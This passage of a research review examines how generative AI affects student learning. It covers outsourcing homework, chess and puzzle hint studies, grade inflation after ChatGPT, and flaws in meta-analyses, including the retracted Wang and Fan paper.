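The half minute for detection could be a 1% chance of trouble that the student would spend 50 minutes to avoid. With a supervisor in the room, the chance might be 50%, which would raise the half minute to 25 minutes. The student would then do both problems without help, which fits the placement-test results.

The example also shows why study time is a poor guide to how often students outsource graph problems. Outsourcing cuts time on the museum problem from six minutes to one, but on the graph problem only from four minutes to three, even with a chatbot that reads figures well, because the student still has to draw. If students outsourced a fifth of their attempts at each, average time would fall by 17% on the museum problem and 5% on the graph problem. The stable times on ALEKS graph problems therefore don't prove that students did the thinking themselves.

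The rule doesn't account for a student's wish to learn. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student who cares about the topic has a reason to keep working even when a chatbot could do the job, and we could add that to the right-hand side as another drawback of outsourcing. The rule also treats a minute of hard thinking as no worse than a minute of copying. Most students would probably find the thinking worse, and would outsource even when it saved no time.

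### When help is one click away

If the effort of transferring graphical tasks to AI protects them, we would expect people to use AI freely when the help is built into the screen. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this by randomly varying the price of help. The study analysed results for 124 American adults with degrees, who solved puzzles by arranging six objects on a screen to satisfy five logical rules. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again.

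Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point, worth 15 cents in that phase, for each puzzle they solved. They lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no help available. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right answer, so AI errors couldn't affect the results.

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
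|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in objects placed correctly per minute, first to last phase | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

People offered cheap help asked for it twice as often as people offered more expensive help, and improved by about a third less than people offered none. In the last phase they were as accurate as everyone else, but slower. The three groups' gains fell in the order the choice rule predicts, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report one-sided p-values below 0.10, but the usual two-sided tests would give about 0.14 for the number of requests and 0.20 for the difference in gains. The prices also differed by only a little over a cent per request, and about 40% of those who could get help never asked for it.

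A longer trial with chess players found a much larger difference. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess-club members a training app for 12 weeks. All the players had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. The app told every player when a position had an especially good move, but didn't show the move. A randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

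The project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, reports that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap remained weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

Glessmer notes that players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would lower the gain from 64% to about 49%, accounting for less than half of the gap. So players with the button probably also learned less from each game.

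The chess result bears on the idea that operating a tool is itself practice. Players who asked for the best move still had to make it on the board, just as a student who gets coordinates from a chatbot still has to plot them. Making the move did not prevent the loss in learning, presumably because the useful practice in chess is choosing the move. Plotting a parabola involves more than moving a chess piece, so a student might learn a little from it. But a student who copies the lowest point from a chatbot skips the algebra needed to find it.

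The trial doesn't show that the button was worse than having no AI, because both groups got automatic tips. According to Glessmer, both groups improved more than players who hadn't used the platform. But those players weren't a randomized control group, and they probably practised less.

The players' behaviour doesn't fit the idea that students calmly weigh benefits and drawbacks. Pressing the button took the same effort every week, but they pressed it more and more, until they were asking for a move every three or four turns. They told the researchers that they knew this would hurt their learning. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the group with the button chose training without tips.

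Economists would call this a self-control problem. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can use AI to succeed at a project without learning from it. If resisting that temptation takes effort, having AI available can make the researcher worse off even if they never use it. In the same model, though, AI can sometimes lead people to acquire more skill.

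Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait, perhaps for 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting the number of hints in a session. Under the choice rule, both measures make outsourcing less attractive. They might work in a chess app, where the hint button is the easiest source of help, but they would do less for homework, since a student who has to wait can open another chatbot.

How people ask for help may also matter. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) had adults solve a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with GPT-5.5 and then similar puzzles alone. People who explained their own thinking to the chatbot tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These correlations don't show that the way people asked for help affected how well they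 played later. The researchers tried to exclude skilled players, but someone who finds the game confusing is still more likely both to ask for the answer and to play badly afterwards.

AI help works differently when it comes after an attempt. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Feedback on failures improved later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. Players chose when to seek feedback and sought it far more often after successes. A graphing platform could give the more useful kind of feedback by showing an explanation only after the student has drawn something wrong.

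### What course grades add

Studies of university grades cover many more kinds of task. If the choice rule is right, grades should have risen most where AI does the work well and students work unsupervised.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, found roughly this pattern in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. He used a language model to list the tasks in each course's autumn 2022 syllabus, published before ChatGPT came out, and calculated what share involved writing or coding. He compared grades before and after the release. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding than in a course with neither.

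Few courses are at either extreme. On average, writing and coding made up 24% of tasks, which implies a rise of about 3 points for a typical course (0.24 × 13 ≈ 3.1). Nearly all of that 24% was writing, so we can learn little about coding from the study.

Press coverage made the effect sound larger. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* reports that top grades rose by 30% in classes where AI is useful. The 30% is the 13-point estimate divided by 44%, the average share of A grades in 2022, so it also describes the difference between a course with only writing and coding and a course with none. Chirikov's estimates suggest that the extra As came mainly from students who would have got an A− or B+, and the share of C grades did not change significantly, although Axios quotes him as saying that a C student is now an A student.

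The rise also depended on how much take-home work counted toward the grade. In courses where it counted for 30% or less, the estimated effect was 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance. In courses where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger (95% interval roughly 4 to 29). Chirikov concludes that AI was doing students' work for them. This is the most natural reading, since grades should have risen in courses with supervised exams too if AI had simply taught students to write better. The pattern also resembles the response times on the ALEKS placement test, where students got faster at word problems relative to graph problems only when unsupervised.

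As a check, he repeated the analysis with the share of oral presentations in place of writing and coding, and found no effect on grades. But presentations are not graphical tasks, and students give them in front of an audience, so the result could reflect supervision as much as the limits of AI. His task lists also include design work, and repeating the analysis with the share of design tasks would test more directly whether visual work responds differently.

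Two other studies measured exposure to AI by how a course is graded. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) used records from an Israeli university. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.2 million student-course records from a university in the American Midwest.

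| Study | Courses compared | Extra rise in grades after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | All tasks are writing or coding, against none | 0.12 on a 4-point scale |
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% of the grade from home assignments, home exams and presentations, against at most 10% | 0.6 to 1.3 on a 100-point scale |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | Whole grade from work the instructor can't observe, against none of it | 0.01 to 0.07 on a 4-point scale |

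At the Israeli university, students' chance of failing a course fell by about 30%, so grades changed most at the bottom of the scale, whereas in Texas they changed most near the top. Hausman and colleagues' Israeli estimates are also less certain for the second year after ChatGPT's release. When they compared each exposed course with a similar unexposed one, that year's gain was between 0.5 and 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant.

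The range in the Midwestern estimate comes from the pandemic. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in courses with a lot of unsupervised work fell by 0.06 points relative to other courses. If that difference had disappeared by 2023, the effect of AI is 0.01. If it would have continued without AI, the later recovery was due to AI, and the effect is 0.07. More generally, if a share λ of the pandemic difference persisted,

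effect of AI = 0.01 + 0.06λ

Even 0.07 is only about a quarter of the difference between a B and a B+. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused large grade inflation everywhere and that the result depends partly on how researchers treat the pandemic. They are right to be cautious about generalizing from Texas or Israel, but their estimates are too imprecise to contradict the Texas result, since neither 0.01 nor 0.07 differs significantly from 0.12.

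Researchers disagree about which tasks AI can do. Hausman and colleagues count presentations as work suited to AI, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues count them as work that resists it, and Chirikov uses them as a check because he expects no effect. Each choice has some justification, since a chatbot can write the slides and the script but can't stand up and answer questions. Subject is no better a guide to what AI can do, because in the Chinese county exam scores fell most in the social sciences, where relatively few students reported using AI.

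Grades don't measure study time or retention. A course grade combines homework that a student may have done with AI and exams that the student usually took without it, and the instructor may adjust the result to fit a curve. A student could spend as long as before on an essay, have AI polish it, and get a better grade.

Two findings come slightly closer to measuring learning time and unaided performance. After ChatGPT's release, students at the Midwestern university rated the workload of courses with more unsupervised work as relatively lighter, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the effects of the pandemic persisted. In Israel, students who had AI in their first year scored 0.5 points lower in second-year courses that rely on exams and lab work. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.2, so this only weakly supports the researchers' view that early AI use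 may undermine basic skills.

### How the boundary has moved

ChatGPT accepted only text when OpenAI released it, so a student would have had to describe a graph in words. OpenAI let paying users upload images in autumn 2023 and extended this to free users in May 2024. By then, a student could photograph a graph problem and ask for the answer, but still had to draw the answer themselves.

Software that operates a web page came later. In October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a model that could move a cursor and click. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, but only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Subscribers on cheaper paid plans got a similar agent that July.

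The ALEKS learning-time data end in September 2025. They cover more than a year in which any student could upload a screenshot for free, but only about three months, mostly summer holidays, in which a student on an ordinary paid plan could have had an agent do the drawing. Rismanchian and colleagues report that times on graph problems stayed stable throughout, so the ability to upload images evidently didn't save students much time on them.

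Times on graphical tasks may have stayed stable because chatbots still misread many graphs, or because drawing the answer took up most of the time anyway. Some students could also have outsourced the thinking without changing the averages much, as in the invented example. We would expect stable times if drawing was the main obstacle, but that doesn't rule out the other explanations.

We can't predict from general progress in AI when that obstacle will disappear, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still click in the wrong place. Even the board-game experiment with GPT-5.5 doesn't show how well a recent model reads a figure. The researchers gave the model a picture of the board but also told it the best move, so that differences in its accuracy wouldn't affect the results. The most useful measure would be the share of ALEKS graph problems that a current agent can complete from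 start to finish, and how long it takes, which researchers could find out in an afternoon with a test account.

Rismanchian and colleagues recommend using more AI-resistant problems, partly because supervising all practice would be expensive and unfair to poorer institutions. But they call the boundary between resistant and non-resistant problems "a moving target" and say that researchers will have to keep checking it. A school that replaces word problems with graph problems may therefore gain only a few years of protection, and its students would lose useful practice in turning a story into an equation.

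By 2026, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues no longer relied on format. They argue that AI can produce convincing work for most assessments, so what matters is whether the student has to perform without it, as in a closed-book exam or a live demonstration. In the choice rule's terms, transfer and checking now take little effort for most tasks, and the risk of detection is the main deterrent left.

A more capable AI model may improve students' assignments without changing how much they know. Elshall and colleagues (2025) compared two groups in an environmental data science course, one using GPT-3.5 and the other using the more capable GPT-4o. The GPT-4o group did better on realistic assignments, but the groups' exam results did not differ. The comparison wasn't randomized, and both groups had AI, so it can't show whether either group learned more or less than students without it.

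### Why a shrinking gap can mean more outsourcing

The ALEKS analysis estimates AI's effect by comparing time spent on text problems with time spent on graph problems. Once students can outsource graph problems too, this comparison will underestimate the effect, because it misses any drop in time that both types share.

Suppose an outsourced problem takes a fifth as long as one the student solves alone, and that students at first outsource 30% of word problems and no graph problems. Average time on word problems falls to 76% of its original level (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), while time on graph problems is unchanged, so the gap between them is 24%. A few years later, students outsource 50% of word problems and 40% of graph problems. Average time is now 60% of its original level on word problems and 68% on graph problems, so the gap is about 12% (0.60/0.68 ≈ 0.88). An estimate of AI's effect based on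 this gap would halve, even though outsourcing rose on both types of problem.

The regression's quarter effects would absorb the rest of the change, so a fall in time on graph problems would look like the result of a faster website or a change in the student population. Someone looking only at the gap between text and graph problems might conclude that students had started doing their own work again.

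The same thing can happen with test scores. Suppose scores in supervised tests fall from 80% to 72% on word problems and from 75% to 68% on graph problems. The odds of a correct answer fall by 36% on word problems and by 29% on graph problems, but the odds on word problems fall by only about 9% relative to those on graph problems.

This trap probably affects the existing results very little, because times on graph problems were stable until September 2025. It will matter for any update that adds data from 2026 or later. Such an update should report the time spent on each type of problem as well as the gap between them, and compare the same problems with and without supervision. That comparison works even if AI can solve every type of problem, as long as supervision prevents AI use.

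A similar problem affects the course-grade studies. If AI becomes good at tasks that Chirikov counted as unexposed, such as design, grades will rise in the comparison courses and his estimate will shrink, even though students are using AI for more of their work.

### Data that would separate the explanations

In the AI-resistant group of ALEKS problems, figures make the questions harder to give to an AI, and plotting tools make the AI's answers harder to enter. Some problems have only one of these obstacles.

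| | Student types the answer | Student draws the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question in text | Find the number of adults in the museum group | Draw the parabola y = x² − 4x + 3 |
| Question in a figure | Read the slope of a line from its graph | Draw the perpendicular to a displayed line |

If chatbots' trouble reading figures was the main obstacle, students should have got faster at the parabola problem soon after ChatGPT's release, at least on the thinking part, and faster at the slope problem only as AI got better at reading graphs. If drawing the answer was the main obstacle, times on the slope problem should have fallen after free image uploads arrived in May 2024, while times on the parabola and perpendicular problems stayed almost the same. McGraw Hill could check this by relabelling topics it has already logged.

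Researchers would also need to measure how well the chatbots of the time could solve these problems. They could give screenshots of the same slope problems to models released in 2023, 2024 and 2025, where those models are still available. If accuracy jumped in a particular quarter and students' times fell soon afterwards, AI errors had probably been keeping students from finishing faster.

Testing the idea that using the tool is practice requires measuring learning. A platform could randomly assign some students to draw the answer to a problem and others to type it. For the parabola, the typed version would ask for the lowest point and one other point. Half of each group would see a worked solution first, to imitate a student who has asked a chatbot. Everyone would take the same unaided test two weeks later. If drawing teaches something by itself, students who saw the solution and drew the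 graph should remember more than those who saw it and typed the coordinates.

Detailed logs could also help, because they record how students reach an answer. A student working alone will often place a point, move it and try again, while one copying from a chatbot is more likely to do nothing for a minute and then place every point correctly within seconds. Comparing the number of retries before and after 2022 would show whether students were already using chatbots for graph problems while their average times stayed the same. Some strong students also work out the whole answer before touching the mouse, so researchers would need to compare the counts with those from supervised tests.

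## Pooled estimates and why they cannot settle the question

Dozens of research teams have averaged the results of studies on AI and learning, and most report a large benefit. These averages are poor evidence about retention, because students in some of the underlying studies could use ChatGPT during the test, and many of the studies give too little information to compare study times. The best-known average, a gain of 0.867 SD from using ChatGPT, comes from a paper that its journal retracted in April 2026. In programming, one team looked separately at exams that students took without AI and found an average effect close to zero.

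### How researchers combine studies

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of results from separate studies. Researchers first put the results on a common scale by dividing the difference between the AI group and the comparison group by the SD of the scores. Most use a version called Hedges' g, which slightly shrinks estimates from small samples. They then give more weight to more precise studies. If the true effect may differ between studies, they usually set

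weight = 1/(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the study's standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies.

When true effects vary widely between studies, small studies get almost as much weight in the pooled average as large ones. Suppose a large trial finds no effect, with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one finds a gain of 0.9 SD, with a standard error of 0.3. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the variance between studies (τ²) is 0, the large trial gets nine times the weight of the small one, and the average is 0.09 SD. If τ² is 0.25, the large trial gets only 1.3 times the weight, and the average rises to 0.39 SD.

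A pooled average is easy to interpret only if the studies measured the same outcome, made fair comparisons and were equally likely to be included regardless of their results. A statistical model can account for AI helping more in some classes than in others, but that doesn't make a homework score and a closed-book exam measure the same thing.

### A popular paper and its retraction

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published their meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal, in May 2025. They recommended broad use of ChatGPT in education. An effect of 0.867 SD would move a median student to about the 81st percentile. Readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

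Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway soon asked the journal to consider retracting it. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, they report many errors in the data that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. Two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had not resolved these problems.

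Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* reports that the number of included studies was inconsistent and that Wang and Fan had not weighted the studies properly. The average also didn't match their own forest plot, a chart that shows each study's result and the combined estimate. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic concluded from the plot that the effect should have been closer to 0.5, even before correcting anything else. That would move a median student to about the 69th percentile instead of the 81st. They also found a retracted study in the pool, several mislabelled ones, and some that were too small or reported implausibly large effects.

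The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In a notice quoted by 404 Media, it cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and said that Wang and Fan had not responded to letters about the retraction. The journal didn't list the discrepancies in the notice, but Springer Nature told Plagiarism Today that the critique was largely responsible for the decision.

In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, another team reanalysed the same 51 studies. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish favourable results, they found much smaller effects and no evidence of a benefit. ChatGPT may still have a benefit, but these studies can't establish one.

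Some critics thought the paper had appeared too soon to be reliable. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media that researchers could hardly have run, reviewed and published dozens of good studies in two and a half years. His warning is reasonable for the pool as a whole, but it doesn't apply to every early study. Bastani and colleagues, for example, ran their large trial in Turkey within a year of ChatGPT's release.

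### What the pooled studies compared

Wang and Fan's average would have been hard to interpret even with correct arithmetic. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked the studies behind it and those behind a similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which reported a gain of 0.70 SD. Two people independently coded every article. Of Wang and Fan's 51 articles, the team excluded a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study without a proper comparison group, a paper that was itself a meta-analysis, and two studies in which students never used ChatGPT themselves.

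| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons analysed | 63 | 46 |
| Measured learning directly, for example with a test | 48 | 36 |
| Of these, ChatGPT used during the final test | 7 | 8 |
| Study time equal or probably equal | 21 | 16 |
| Study time different or probably different | 4 | 2 |
| Too little information about study time | 38 | 28 |

The two pools are not independent, because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were also in Deng and colleagues' review.

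In one study, students translated a text with ChatGPT during the test while the comparison group translated by hand, so the result measures how well students perform with assistance.

After removing such cases, Lawson and colleagues counted 28 comparisons in Wang and Fan's pool that tested learning directly, without letting students use ChatGPT on the test. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 18 of them and significantly worse in one. But the team could confirm for only two of the 18 that both groups had equal study time, equal practice for the test and similar teaching. In many studies, the ChatGPT group had feedback or help with problems that the comparison group didn't get. Those results may show the value of feedback, which a teacher could also give.

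Lawson and colleagues count unequal study time as a flaw. It is one when a study measures learning per hour, but a study of AI's total effect should let study time vary and must still report it. About 60% of the comparisons in each pool gave too little information to tell whether study time differed.

### Sixty-seven meta-analyses

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. It matters most for small studies. With 20 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 SD to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If AI had no effect and journals published only significant gains from studies of that size, every published gain would be at least that large.

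To look for publication bias across the whole field, František Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses for *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. They found strong evidence that the bias was severe. After correcting for it, they estimated an average effect of 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. The 95% credible interval, the range likely to contain the true average, runs from 0.000 to 0.323.

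The effects also varied widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.521 to +1.908. At the low end, AI would move a median student down to about the 6th percentile, and at the high end, up to about the 97th. If the predicted effects follow a bell curve, about 41% are below zero. A teacher who knew only the average could therefore predict very little about a particular class.

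Real differences between classrooms are unlikely to explain all of that range. Very few educational programmes move students by 1.9 SD, so some of the extreme results probably come from faulty studies, tests taken with AI help or mistakes in copying data. Bartoš and colleagues looked for kinds of study in which AI consistently helped and found none. Their pool includes studies from before 2023, so their figure isn't an estimate for ChatGPT alone, though they found no substantial difference between the earlier and later studies.

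They still think it plausible that AI helps people learn. But they conclude that the evidence is too weak to support recommendations for schools, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The article also describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who examined a sample of these meta-analyses and judged that none had a valid basis for its claims.

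### Programming: faster work, higher scores and what else?

Alanazi and colleagues' *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Tools on Learning Outcomes in Computer Programming* (2025) seems to show the pattern that worries teachers. According to its abstract, AI tools significantly reduced the time students spent on tasks (−0.69 SD) and raised their performance scores (+0.86 SD), but gave no significant advantage in "learning success or ease of understanding" (+0.16 SD).

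The result for time is wrong as published. The reported 95% interval, −2.13 to −0.74, leaves out the estimate of −0.69. It also excludes zero, which is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.34. An upper limit of +0.74 would resolve both problems, because the interval would then be centred on −0.695 and imply a p-value of about 0.35. AI may well have saved time, but this analysis doesn't establish it.

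The third result combines students' perceptions of their own success and understanding, so it isn't a measure of learning in the usual sense. It comes from three studies, and leaving out one of them changes the estimate from +0.16 to −0.03. The results for time and performance come from four studies each, although the abstract refers to 35.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) provides much better evidence. It pools exam results from ten studies with 1,069 participants and notes whether students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam.

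| Exam | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.14 | −0.18 to +0.47 |
| AI allowed in the exam | +0.76 | +0.24 to +1.28 |
| AI not allowed in the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to +0.24 |

The overall figure of 0.14 is roughly a weighted average of 0.76 for exams that allowed AI and −0.06 for exams that did not, with weights of one quarter and three quarters, so it describes neither kind of exam. Whether the exam allowed AI explained about 45% of the variation between studies, while the length of the course, the programming language and the students' level of education explained none.

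Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the exam, so the size of the effect under that condition is uncertain. The estimate for exams taken without AI doesn't show harm, since its interval includes both a moderate loss and a moderate gain. Six of the ten studies were not fully experimental.

### How an average can rise when retention falls

Lena, the hypothetical student from the start of this report, scored 22 points higher on homework with a chatbot and 2 points higher on a test the next day, but 10 points lower after four weeks. Suppose three research teams each study a class with the same average differences and a standard deviation of 20 points on every test, and each team publishes one result.

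| What the team measured | Difference with the chatbot | In SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, with AI available | +22 points | +1.1 |
| Unaided test, next day | +2 points | +0.1 |
| Unaided test, four weeks later | −10 points | −0.5 |
| Average of the three | | +0.23 |

A meta-analysis that gave these studies equal weight would estimate that the chatbot raised learning by 0.23 SD, even though students in all three classes would remember less after a month. More studies of the same three kinds, in the same proportions, would narrow the interval around 0.23 but would not move the average closer to −0.5.

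With Lena's numbers, a pool of only homework scores and four-week tests would have a positive average once homework made up more than about 31% of the results. In Wang and Fan's pool, students used ChatGPT during 8 of the 36 final tests, or 22%. At that share, a loss of 0.5 SD would look like a loss of only 0.14. Mixing outcomes can hide most of a loss, but it can't by itself explain an average of 0.867.

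Students with GPT Base in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did better in practice and worse in the exam, so even this single trial could count as evidence for or against AI, depending on which score went into the pool. The commentary *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises Deng and colleagues for setting out to study learning but reporting an effect on "academic performance".

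### Sorting the studies first

Published averages differ widely. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* pooled test scores, grades and other measures of achievement from 52 studies and found an average gain of 1.19 SD. *LLAMA LIMA*, a regularly updated meta-analysis of mathematics learning, found an average gain of 0.42 SD across 21 studies in its second version (95% credible interval 0.13 to 0.72). It found little sign of publication bias, but allowing for possible bias widened the interval to between 0.00 and 0.72 (*LLAMA LIMA*, 2026).

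Contractor and Reyes used a stricter rule, including only randomized experiments that gave students AI while they were learning and then tested them without it. Across 14 such studies, excluding their own, the average gain was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). This is the most relevant published average for unaided performance, and it makes a general loss from using AI look unlikely in experiments of this kind. It is close to Bartoš and colleagues' corrected figure, but neither result confirms the other because the two teams pooled very different outcomes and kinds of AI.

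Even this average combines different kinds of studies. Contractor and Reyes note that students in many experiments chose how long to work, and that many researchers tested specially designed tools instead of ordinary chatbots. Suppose AI raises learning per hour by 20% but leads students to study for 30% less time when they can stop early. Students would then learn 20% more in a trial with fixed study time, but 16% less in one where they chose how long to study (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84). Averaging these results would give a gain of 2%, which is wrong for both trials.

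A useful pooled estimate would sort results by:

- whether students could use AI during the test
- how long after learning they took it
- whether study time was fixed or students could stop when they liked
- what kind of task they did, such as solving word problems, drawing graphs or writing essays
- whether they had an ordinary chatbot or a tool designed to teach

Researchers should also record what the comparison group did, such as taking notes or working without any tool. If a study reports both assisted and unaided scores, they should include both but analyze them separately.

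There aren't yet enough studies to do this well. For unaided tests alone, three lengths of delay, fixed or free study time, two kinds of task and two kinds of AI make 24 combinations, more than the number of studies in Contractor and Reyes's pool. Of the trials described earlier, only two, Barcaui's and Bergh and Vassar's, clearly used an ordinary chatbot, let participants stop early and gave an unaided test after a fixed delay of at least a day. Their tasks and delays were too different for an average of the two to be very informative.
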